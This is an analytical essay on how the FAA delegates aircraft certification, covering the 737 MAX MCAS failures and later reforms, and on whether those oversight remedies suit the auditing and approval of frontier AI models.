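Certifying an airliner produces far more material than a government team could review. Lockheed estimated around 1980 that a new wide-body aircraft would need about 300,000 drawings and changes, 2,000 engineering reports and 1,600 hours of test flights. The FAA's team for a new airliner had 20 to 30 people, most of whom also had other duties, while Boeing expected to have about 4,000 engineers working on its 767 at the peak. For 25 officials to check all of Lockheed's drawings and changes in five years, each would have had to check nearly ten every working day.

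Designees also work on the design every day, so they know it in more detail than any official could. The company doesn't have to wait for an FAA engineer to be free, and Boeing told GAO that using designees had significantly reduced certification time.

GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004) identifies stretching the FAA's resources as the main strength of its designee programmes. Designees handle familiar technology, which lets the FAA concentrate on new and complex designs. GAO also found that FAA headquarters had evaluated only six of the 18 programmes in seven years, but found no direct link between uneven oversight and particular safety problems.

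This division of labour depends on the FAA still being able to tell what is new in a design and recognise a designee's wrong answer. If it can't, it may reserve the wrong items for its own review and spend its time on familiar ones.

### The 1980 study

In May 1979 a DC-10 lost an engine while taking off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. A panel of 13 independent experts led by George Low, a former head of NASA, then spent six months examining how the FAA certified aircraft, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*.

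The panel called the designee system "not only appropriate but indispensable", but it found the FAA's own engineers less competent and less up to date than those in industry. The FAA's engineers usually gave the designees' reports only a cursory review, and concentrated on details at the expense of the overall design. They seldom asked whether an existing rule suited a new kind of aircraft. The FAA lagged behind industry in composite materials, avionics (aircraft electronics) and active control systems, among other fields.

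Some of the reasons had little to do with talent. Engineers in the two regional offices that certified most airliners spent 60 to 75% of their time on work other than certification. The office responsible for Douglas, the maker of the DC-10, had gone nearly a year with many posts vacant, including that of the chief engineer, who would have chaired its certification board. Staff also feared that their superiors would not support them if they went beyond the letter of a regulation. Beim later heard the same worry from bank examiners.

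The panel based its comparison on discussions with FAA and industry engineers and did not test anyone's competence. But it had no obvious reason to understate the competence of the FAA's staff while endorsing the system they supervised. It credited the satisfactory quality of American aircraft largely to the companies and their designees, so the good safety record was not evidence that the FAA's reviews were catching many problems.

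### Delegating what the FAA did not understand

Thirteen years later the FAA was delegating more, and its engineers had fallen further behind. Mead (1993) reported in *Aircraft Certification*, GAO's testimony to Congress, that the number of designees working on new airliner designs rose from 299 in 1980 to 1,287 in 1992, while the number of FAA engineers and test pilots responsible for those designs rose only from 89 to 117. Each therefore had about 11 designees to oversee, up from about three.

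The FAA delegated 95% of the certification work on the Boeing 747-400, which it approved in 1989. Its staff estimated that it had delegated 70 to 75% of such work in the early 1980s. The additional delegation included the 747-400's complex flight management system, which handled navigation and monitored other systems. According to an internal FAA study, the agency's engineers did not understand this system well enough to help decide how to test it or to verify that it met the rules, so they left approval of the entire system to Boeing's designees. They also delegated key analyses of ten other systems, including the brakes, that the FAA had kept for its own staff on earlier projects.

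The FAA delegated some parts of the 747-400's certification because they were novel, although the case for delegation was that the agency would hand over routine work and keep the novel parts.

Limited training and staff turnover made this worse. Only one of the 12 engineers responsible for approving aircraft software in Seattle and Los Angeles attended a software course between fiscal years 1990 and 1992. In the Seattle branch that certified electrical, mechanical and software systems, the share of engineers with at least six years' certification experience fell from 58% in 1987 to about 17% in April 1993. Boeing officials said each new project brought new FAA staff whom the company had to educate. The FAA was therefore learning about new technology partly from the company whose claims it was supposed to judge.

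Aircraft had nevertheless remained fairly safe. Of the 122 accidents between 1983 and 1992 that destroyed an airliner and had an official cause, 16 resulted from failures of the design, systems or structure and 84 from crew errors. Mead credited the manufacturers for this record and said it was unclear how much the FAA's staff contributed to it.

One exception was the 1991 crash of a Boeing 767 in Thailand, which killed 223 people. A thrust reverser, a device that slows an aircraft on landing, had deployed in flight. Investigators concluded that no flight or wind-tunnel tests had verified the manufacturer's assumptions about this failure at high speed. A US investigator told GAO he thought the FAA had added little value in this case. A better engineer at the FAA might have asked for the tests, though Boeing's own experts had also missed the danger.

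### Specialists and a laboratory of its own

In 1979 the FAA began trying to rebuild its expertise by creating posts for National Resource Specialists, senior experts whom its certification engineers could consult in fields such as crash dynamics and composite materials. The FAA now calls them Chief Scientific and Technical Advisors. The 1980 panel went further and proposed a central engineering organisation that would start with 20 to 30 specialists and eventually take in at least half of the FAA's 318 aerospace engineers and 50 test pilots. These experts would make the main decisions on every new design and review it at a few important stages, leaving the daily checking to regional staff and designees.

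The FAA kept its basic approach and hired few specialists. By 1993 it had identified a need for 23, authorised 11 posts and filled eight, saying it could not attract qualified people. It also had no rule on when engineers should consult the specialists it had. One specialist told GAO he had learned from someone in the industry that Boeing's design for the 777 left out "crack stoppers", which keep cracks in the aircraft's skin from growing to a dangerous size. The certification engineer had not asked for help because she didn't think there was a problem. The specialist intervened, and said Boeing was reviewing its tests as a result.

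Her explanation implies that any pool of experts that others must choose to consult can miss problems, because people who don't recognise a difficulty won't ask about it. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993), the report behind Mead's testimony, recommended involving specialists early in every certification. In May 1996 the FAA issued guidance to that effect, along with clearer rules on which tasks its own staff had to perform. It had meanwhile reduced its estimate of how many specialists it needed to 18, and by July 1996 it had hired two more.

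The FAA also has a Technical Center near Atlantic City, New Jersey, where its staff do research and testing, including on aircraft fires. The history of cabin fire rules shows why a regulator needs such experiments. In the 1970s the FAA proposed rules to make cabin materials less flammable and to limit their smoke and toxic fumes. Researchers then found that small laboratory tests were little like a fire in a full-size aircraft, and the FAA withdrew the proposals in 1977. By 1980 it was running large-scale tests with NASA and the industry.

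A laboratory like this helps the FAA write better rules, but someone must judge whether a particular aircraft meets them. CBER's researcher-reviewers connect research to product review by doing both. At the FAA, that connection depends more on certification engineers knowing when to consult the laboratory or a specialist.

### What auditors found before 2018

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) examined six companies with ODAs and the FAA offices that oversaw them. By then, about 80 organisations held an ODA. Available figures for the share of work the FAA delegates measure different things, so they give only a rough picture.

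| When | What the figure covers | Share delegated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Certification work on new airliners (staff estimate) | 70–75% | Mead |
| 1989 | Certification work on the Boeing 747-400 | 95% | Mead |
| 2004 | All designee programmes, including pilots' medical examinations | More than 90% | GAO |
| 2011 | Findings of compliance for one new aircraft design | About 90% | DOT Office of Inspector General |
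| 2015 | One manufacturer's design decisions for its own aircraft | About 90% | DOT Office of Inspector General |

Delegation was already about this high before the ODA rule, which mainly changed who chose and supervised the people doing the work. Trivial and vital findings also count equally in these percentages. An agency that kept the most important 5% of findings and understood them might do better than one that kept 30% and approved whatever it received.

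The FAA checked little of the remaining work. In fiscal year 2014, 70 of the 159 engineers and inspectors (44%) on the six oversight teams did not complete the minimum number of inspections, partly because the teams thought one inspection for each technical specialty was enough. An inspector responsible for nearly 400 people at one manufacturer reviewed the work of nine, when a reasonable statistical sample would have been almost 60. Of the 411 unit members at the six companies' suppliers, the FAA reviewed 16, all from one company.

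The FAA often looked for unimportant problems. About half of the 123 problems that its audits found at five of the companies were minor, such as a firm using its marketing name instead of its official one. In another case, the FAA and a company took more than a year to settle what to do about informal notes left in a project folder. Checking paperwork takes much less knowledge than judging a flight control system, so engineers who are short of time or expertise may end up concentrating on it. The 2015 audit blamed poor guidance and a lack of data and did not test whether the staff understood the technology, so it is weaker evidence of an expertise gap than the 1980 and 1993 findings.

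The earlier audit came closer to testing that. In the FAA's own audits from 2005 to 2008, before ODA took full effect, the DOT Office of Inspector General counted 45 cases suggesting that FAA engineers had not carefully reviewed a company's certification plan in advance. One plan did not show that the aircraft's flight controls met the rules on design and construction, and an FAA engineer missed the omission. Under ODA, the agency might not have another chance to notice such a gap until its next visit, which could be a year or more later.

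Four of the companies' internal audits recorded employees' worries about undue pressure, which could lead them to rush safety-critical work. The FAA received such audits but did not use them consistently to decide where to focus its oversight. Boeing, the only company with a dedicated FAA office, had about 40 officials overseeing it, but the FAA had not yet included that office in its staffing model. The agency promised the auditors that better tools for finding the riskiest work would be ready by the end of March 2017, the month in which it certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

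## The Boeing 737 MAX and the repair of delegation

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed another 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States three days after the second crash.

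Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but later delegated that review to Boeing's ODA unit, a group of company employees who act for the agency.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes in detail how this happened. The FAA commissioned it from a team of 28 people from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, chaired by a former head of the US accident investigation board. The team members from the FAA had not worked on certifying the MAX. The team spent two weeks reviewing certification documents held by Boeing.

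### How MCAS grew

Boeing first added MCAS because the MAX might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling requirements in tight turns at high speed. The software moved the stabiliser, a horizontal surface at the tail that normally keeps the aircraft balanced, to change how heavy the pilot's control column felt. Boeing found during test flights that the MAX also behaved unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, when the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions and, in 2016, gave the software more power to turn the nose down.

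MCAS took its readings from a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspect a faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall in both crashes. The software did not compare the reading with a second sensor's, and it could reset and push the nose down again. The FAA later listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft.

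Boeing relied on pilots to correct any false activation, and assumed that they would need one second to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily handle. If the pilot took eight seconds, the stabiliser would move twice as far. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind these times, and cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they were expecting something to go wrong. Boeing also assumed that pilots would rebalance the aircraft after each activation, so it treated several activations as no worse than one.

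Another weak step was a multiplication. Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the system failing by one in a thousand, to allow for how often the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions:

P(system failure) × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷, so P(system failure) ≤ 10⁻⁴.

This allowance therefore permitted the system to fail a thousand times more often. The reviewers said that the one-in-a-thousand figure was intended for choosing test flights, and that using it this way was not standard industry practice. An FAA specialist who had seen that step could have questioned it without redoing the whole analysis.

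Boeing's safety assessment also became outdated as the software changed. It covered Revision C of the requirements, in which MCAS worked only at high speed. Boeing added the low-speed function in Revision D and certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the reviewers found no documented safety analysis of either. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to update the assessment.

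A separate analysis of combined failures had the same problem. Boeing had rated as catastrophic a case in which one sensor stopped working while the other gave false readings. It assumed that this worst case covered the lesser ones and did not repeat the analysis after adding MCAS, so it missed the new danger from a single sensor giving false readings.

### What reached the FAA's specialists

The Department of Transportation's inspector general compiled a timeline of the certification (DOT OIG 2020). According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of the speed trim system on earlier 737s, so the FAA did not focus on it. Boeing also indicated that the software would not activate often, and the FAA did not review it in detail.

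When Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016, it did not send the FAA documents describing the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change anyway, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they did not.

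Other documents did not help the FAA understand MCAS either. Boeing had produced many of the certification documents by revising those for the previous 737, which left the description of MCAS scattered across several of them. The FAA received only a summary of the MCAS hazard analysis, and it arrived when the aircraft was about to begin its official flight tests, too late to influence the design. During certification, a decision to remove MCAS from the draft pilots' manual also left the FAA's training board without a full picture of the system.

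The FAA initially let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the project's certification plans, which set out how the company would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules. It later handed over more. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA also delegated final approval of MCAS to Boeing late in the process. FAA certification engineers first reviewed the software in detail after the Lion Air crash, and some had never seen a full account of how it worked.

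The rules made this easier. The MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to reassess only the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected. Boeing had not changed the angle sensor, and adding MCAS did not affect how it worked, so the sensor fell outside the reassessment. But a false reading, once a manageable fault, could now cause MCAS to move the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers also examine "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensor.

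### Missing expertise, withheld information or pressure

The FAA had too few experts. Its office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's ODA organisation had about 1,500, more than 60 for every FAA engineer. The engineers also had certification work of their own. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new and had little certification experience. The FAA also employed very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines and the field most relevant to Boeing's four-second assumption. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that staff shortages may have left too few FAA specialists involved in the project, but it could not establish how experienced the engineers were.

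The reviewers also believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood what MCAS did, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. If they are right, the FAA had people who could have recognised the danger but lacked the facts, which suggests that the main problem was missing information rather than missing expertise. However, the reviewers made this judgement after two crashes had made the danger much easier to see, so they may have overestimated what FAA engineers would have noticed in 2016.

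How much Boeing hid on purpose is less clear. Some of its engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker, so they may have sincerely seen no reason to draw attention to it. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The inspector general attributed the FAA's "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS to limitations in the agency's guidance and processes, and said that communication gaps had made certification less effective.

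The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), it blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by the company's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST lists a "culture of concealment" among the main factors in the committee's report. The majority party's staff wrote the report, so it deserves some caution.

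In its January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training evaluators about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only pilot whom prosecutors charged. The admission is good evidence for the committee's claim that Boeing withheld information about training, but it does not establish that Boeing's engineers deliberately hid the single sensor or the outdated safety assessment from certification specialists.

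The evidence on management pressure is less consistent. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported signs of undue pressure on unit members who worked on the MAX. Boeing's procedures also called for members to try to solve problems inside the unit before involving FAA experts, and to submit a summary of any conversation with the agency. The 2020 timeline recorded undue pressure on Boeing's unit during the same years, but Insurance Journal reports that none of it directly concerned the MAX. Neither inquiry traced a particular decision about MCAS to a manager's pressure.

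In 2021 DOT OIG concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit still did not ensure its members' independence. Pressure may also have affected the work to return the MAX to service after the crashes. Senate Commerce Committee staff, whose investigation began with whistleblower complaints, concluded that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA simulator tests done as part of that work, which measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

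Missing information was probably the main reason the FAA's specialists did not question MCAS. The shortage of experts made it less likely that anyone would notice the gaps, and the Changed Product Rule gave them little reason to look. A much larger team working from the same scattered documents might also have missed the danger, though it would have had more time to ask how the parts fitted together.

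### What Congress changed

Congress had long encouraged the FAA to delegate certification, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) notes. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but tried to make it safer by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Four of the act's main provisions address weaknesses in the MAX's certification.

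| Weakness | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers could choose unit members without the FAA's agreement | The FAA must approve new members |
| FAA specialists did not know how MCAS worked or had changed | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including how automatic systems can affect an aircraft's flight |
| The FAA delegated MCAS without testing Boeing's assumptions about pilots | The FAA must check such assumptions before it delegates findings on critical features |
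| Unit members faced pressure from the company | Supervisors must not interfere with members' work for the FAA |

The disclosure duty comes closest to addressing the central failure. It applies according to what a system can do, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by treating the system as familiar. Still, the FAA needs enough specialists to read what it receives, and a company could comply by sending thousands of pages in which the important change is hard to find. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had recommended that the FAA refuse descriptions scattered across several documents.

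The limit on delegation restores part of the older principle that the FAA keeps the most critical decisions. It also adds to the work of the agency's human-factors specialists, of whom it had few. Approving unit members lets the FAA reject unqualified candidates, but approved members still depend on the manufacturer for pay and promotion.

Progress on the Changed Product Rule has been slow. DOT OIG made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the FAA agreed to all of them. DOT OIG's record still lists two as open, including one to update this rule. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026) shows that a committee was still considering the 2020 law's requirements for the rule in spring 2026.

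The law also set up an expert panel to examine the safety culture and delegation arrangements of companies such as Boeing. In February 2024 the panel reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff over safety culture. Boeing had changed how its unit members were managed, which made it harder for their managers to interfere or retaliate, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. A legal ban on interference is difficult to enforce when the retaliation is a small pay rise, because a manager can usually give another reason for it.

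### The door plug and the factory

In January 2024, a month before the panel reported, a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight over Portland, Oregon. The plug, which is the size of a door, fills an opening for an emergency exit that some airlines do not need. The aircraft landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without refitting the bolts.

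Boeing's design for the plug was sound as long as the bolts were installed. A design review would therefore not have prevented the accident, which resulted from how the company built the aircraft and recorded the work.

The FAA audits Boeing's factories for such problems. Its inspectors may find something small, such as debris on the floor, or a wider failure in training or manufacturing instructions (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024). DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged this oversight ineffective. The report made 16 recommendations, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *FAA’s ‘failing system’ of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024).

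The FAA did not require its inspectors to look at "first article inspections", in which a manufacturer checks early examples of a part to confirm that its process can make the part correctly. The FAA's computer system could not show whether the same violation had happened before. The agency needs to recognise repeated violations to correct a process that keeps producing loose or missing bolts, rather than only fixing each bolt. According to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), the FAA had also not assessed how well Boeing's safety management system worked.

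The FAA itself had issued the final certificate for the Alaska Airlines aircraft. View from the Wing, a travel blog that favours delegation, points out that Boeing delivered the aircraft in October 2023, when only FAA staff could certify a new MAX. The blog is right that removing Boeing's authority to issue the final certificate did not prevent the accident. By the time an aircraft reaches final certification, cabin lining covers the door plug, and an inspector would have to rely largely on Boeing's records to know that anyone had opened it.

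### How Boeing regained the final signature

An airworthiness certificate is the last approval each finished aircraft needs. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production defects. The FAA had been issuing the MAX certificates itself for more than four years when the door-plug accident happened, although Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) dates Boeing's loss of this authority to that accident. The accident did lead the FAA to cap production of the MAX.

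FAA officials had tried to return the authority to Boeing in August 2023. The inspector general criticised the attempt because it did not rest on objective criteria, according to View from the Wing. Problems found on 737s were increasing at the time, and officials had relied on only three inspections for their decision about the 787. The FAA still had no criteria for when to return the authority when the inspector general's report came out in October 2024, according to AIN.

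The next attempt was better designed. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA 2025). On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. Boeing regained the authority to issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July, and the FAA continued to inspect and audit the factories (FAA 2026).

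Alternating weeks gives a fairer comparison than comparing one year with another. Both sets of aircraft came from the same factories over the same period, so a general improvement in Boeing's work should have affected both about equally. The result is some evidence that Boeing's inspectors were not much more lenient about common defects, because if they had been, they should have reported noticeably fewer of them.

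The comparison is less informative about rare, serious defects. Suppose each side inspected 200 aircraft, and one in a hundred had a serious defect. An inspector who caught every such defect would find two on average, and one who missed half would find one. But the worse inspector would have about a 39% chance of finding at least as many as the better one. The FAA did not give the number of aircraft or defects in its announcement, or say how close the results had to be to count as comparable, so outsiders cannot work out how large a difference the trial could have detected.

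Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own staff and that the company wanted its authority back. This gave them reason to be careful during the eight-month comparison, and they may become less careful once it ends. The FAA could test this by taking over the issuing of certificates for a few randomly chosen weeks each year and publishing its results alongside Boeing's.

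The company's inspectors and the government's could also have missed the same defects. Both can miss a defect behind a cabin panel, as they did with the door plug. View from the Wing suggests, based on the comparable findings, that having the FAA issue certificates directly adds no safety value. This may be roughly true of the final inspection, but the findings cannot establish it, because they would also be comparable if both sides inspected equally badly.

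A better argument for returning the authority is that the FAA has few inspectors, and an hour spent on the factory floor while workers are closing a door plug is probably more useful than an hour spent on the finished aircraft. The agency says it will use the time saved to look for risks earlier in production. The effect on the safety of Boeing's aircraft will depend on whether the FAA does this and whether it has fixed the weaknesses the inspector general found in its factory oversight.

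The trial compared inspections of finished aircraft and did not test whether Boeing's engineers can safely approve a new design. An inspector who checked that MCAS matched the approved design would have passed it, because the fault was in the design. The July decision also did not allow Boeing to approve on its own two new versions of the aircraft, the MAX 7 and MAX 10.

### The rules proposed in June 2026

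In June 2026 the FAA proposed changes to the design rules for airliners that would speed up certification and bring US requirements closer to Europe's, according to *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications* (Shepardson, 2026). When a design does not fit the existing rules, the FAA can write a special condition for it, grant an exemption, or accept another method that it considers equally safe. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal would write frequently used approvals of this kind into the standard rules. The FAA calls the proposal deregulatory but expects it to maintain or increase safety. It has extended the public comment period.

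If the FAA has granted the same approval many times, negotiating it again for each aircraft wastes specialists' time. Common American and European rules would also spare manufacturers from satisfying two sets of requirements. Officials on each side could still interpret the same wording differently, as they did over the MD-11, and such disagreements occasionally expose a weak argument.

However, each special condition also gives an FAA specialist a reason to look closely at an unusual feature. Once the standard rules cover that feature, a company's unit may approve it without anyone at the FAA checking whether it works differently in the new aircraft. The FAA would still need to check this for features already in use, since MCAS was already on the tanker when Boeing adapted it for the MAX.

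## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions these remedies need

Plans for regulating frontier AI often start from an industry that seems to have solved the problem. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed scheme for approving AI models before release, takes most of its design from the FAA's approval of aircraft types. It calls the FAA process remarkably successful because American commercial aviation had only two deaths after 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. An argument of this kind has three premises:

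1. A remedy narrowed the expertise gap in one industry.
2. It worked there because of certain conditions.
3. Frontier AI meets those conditions.

Even in aviation, the claim that the remedy worked is open to doubt. The count of two deaths excludes the 346 people who died in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, although the FAA had approved the aircraft. A good safety record also does not show that the regulator understood what it approved, because the manufacturers may deserve most of the credit.

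A remedy that worked in another field may not work for frontier AI. In *New rules?*, Davies and Smakman (2024) compared AI with British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, and warned that these fields are not neatly comparable to AI. Each remedy depends on some conditions more than others.

| Condition | Remedy that depends on it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed standard | Delegation | A designee needs a rule to check the design against |
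| Slow enough change | Long assessments by rapporteurs or reviewers | Findings must stay true for longer than it takes to reach them |
| Expertise outside the firms | Pooled assessors | A network can share only the experts its members have |
| Observable failures | Backtesting | The supervisor needs results to compare with the forecasts |
| Several similar firms | Horizontal reviews | An odd answer stands out only beside other answers |
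| Power to withhold approval | Reviews funded by user fees | Companies pay and disclose because they cannot sell otherwise |

### A standard to check against

Boeing and the FAA can disagree about a calculation of a wing's strength, but both know what load the wing has to carry. Frontier AI has few such requirements. The main challenges that *Certified Safe* lists for its own scheme include writing a specific and complete set of requirements and devising reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one.

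Frontier AI still had no settled standard in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors as nascent. Companies can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their confidential information. American bank regulators also left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance on models.

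Delegation would therefore be premature for many safety questions. An AI company's employee could certify that she had run a test properly, but not that a model that passed it was safe.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting with broad principles, such as that a system should be safe and secure, and making them more specific as knowledge improves. Principles go out of date more slowly than detailed rules and encourage less box-ticking. But they are more expensive to enforce, because officials have to judge whether a company has done enough.

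Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators with limited expertise can still judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, since criticising a plan is usually easier than writing one. But regulators can know too little even to judge, as when the FAA's engineers did not understand the Boeing 747-400's flight management system well enough to check it. A regulator that starts with principles needs good experts sooner than one that inherits clear rules.

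### Models that change during the review

According to *Certified Safe*, the computing power used to train AI models had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. At that rate, it would grow about fivefold in 421 days, the average length of the European procedure for a new medicine in 2025. Risk need not grow in proportion to computing power, but a company could easily move on to another model before assessors finished a review that long.

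Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies adjust a model or the software around it and people use it differently. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. Auditors would periodically examine safety culture and other things that change slowly, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

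This is closer to bank supervision than to drug approval. An examiner who works inside an AI company could hear about a change while staff were still planning it. Much of what she learned about the company would also remain useful after it replaced any one model.

### Experts who do not work for the developers

The EMA can pool assessors because national agencies already employ them, but AI regulators have no comparable network. Von Knebel's view that almost all the relevant expertise is inside the companies may now be somewhat too strong. The more than 40 contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* come from universities, research institutes and specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and none lists a frontier developer as an employer. But carrying out audits is harder than writing about them, and Brundage and colleagues consider expanding the supply of auditors quickly without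 lowering their quality an urgent challenge.

Regulation may help create outside expertise, so a government may not need to wait for that expertise before regulating, and could wait a long time if it does. In AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Lenhart and Myers West argue that the FDA created a field of expertise by making companies research and document their drugs before selling them. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* similarly says that the agency built its skills by dealing with developers when they sought approval. The FDA has had more than a century to build those skills, however.

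### Failures that outsiders can see

A supervisor with access to a popular AI system's records could measure common faults, such as incorrect medical advice or defective code, much more precisely than a bank supervisor can measure VaR exceptions, because the system answers a great many requests while a bank produces one trading result a day. Davies and Smakman see a strong case for such monitoring after release, because a system that works in one setting may fail in another. They also found that regulators in some of the sectors they studied had not monitored products particularly well.

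A regulator can learn less from a company's record, however, when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing one each year and a careless company has a 10% chance. The chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is 95% for the careful company and 59% for the careless one. Five clean years would therefore be weak evidence that a company was careful, and waiting for more evidence would risk a catastrophe.

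Some failures are also hidden from outsiders. A model can cause harm while the company is using it only internally, as Brundage and colleagues point out, yet most outside assessments rely on public information and products. Even when a failure is visible, its cause may be hard to trace. In 1937 investigators could test bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide and find antifreeze in them. But an AI product may combine components from several companies, which the AI Now Institute expects will make it harder to establish who is liable for harm.

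### Enough companies to compare

There is no exact number of firms at which comparing them becomes useful. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) assumes six advanced AI developers, two with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth each. Six would be enough for a horizontal review but too few for statistical studies like those that showed banks habitually underestimated risk. Comparison could also miss a mistake that all the firms share, since all the frontier models of 2024 used the same basic design, the transformer. But having few companies makes direct oversight more feasible. The FAA delegates partly because it has so much certification work, while an AI regulator might have only a dozen or so important models to examine in a year.

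### The power to stop a release

The FDA has influence because it controls entry to the market. In 2024, the AI Now Institute found no equivalent control over AI companies in the United States, and said that large technology firms often treat regulatory fines as a routine expense. Congress gave the FDA the power to demand evidence of safety before sale in 1938, after Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. It added a requirement for trials of effectiveness in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

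As of January 2026, outside auditors usually got confidential information from AI companies through individually negotiated contracts. Brundage and colleagues want governments to encourage audits through insurance requirements and their own purchasing rules. These measures would matter less if a regulator could block a release. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but it does not require official approval before release.

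Requiring approval only before sale would also miss models that a company uses only internally. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes requiring permission before training any model that needs more than a set amount of computing power. The company and the regulator would agree on tests during training, and the company would have to pass them before release. This fits the way companies develop models, but computing power is a rough guide to danger, so the threshold could cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

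### Nine auditing regimes

Stein and colleagues used other industries to work out which AI audits governments should conduct themselves. They examined eight American regimes and one European one:

- approval of civil aircraft, medical software and radio devices
- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, electricity grids and defence contractors
- audits of companies' annual reports, and oversight of credit ratings
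- the EU's rules for large online platforms

For each regime, they recorded who developed the audit method, who collected the evidence and who judged it. They also rated how critical the audit was, using four factors: uncertainty about the risks, possible harm to outsiders, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where these factors were high and a few firms dominated the market, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors did most of the work on radio devices and annual reports.

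They recommend a similar split for AI. Government bodies, or experts they appoint, would run the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require full ("white-box") or partial ("grey-box") access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard "black-box" tests, which use only the model's inputs and outputs.

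The recommendation depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Each field's score, on a scale from 1 to 3, averages the four factors with market concentration, public attention and the rarity of the auditors' skills. Accounting scored 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while advanced AI scored anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Some of the measurements are also crude. The public attention score, for example, comes from the number of Google News results.

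They estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU may need hundreds of people for AI audits. They divided each regulator's auditing staff by the revenue of the industry it regulates, then applied the ratio to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion. The ratio for medical devices gives 100 to 200 people, aviation 600 to 900, and nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000.

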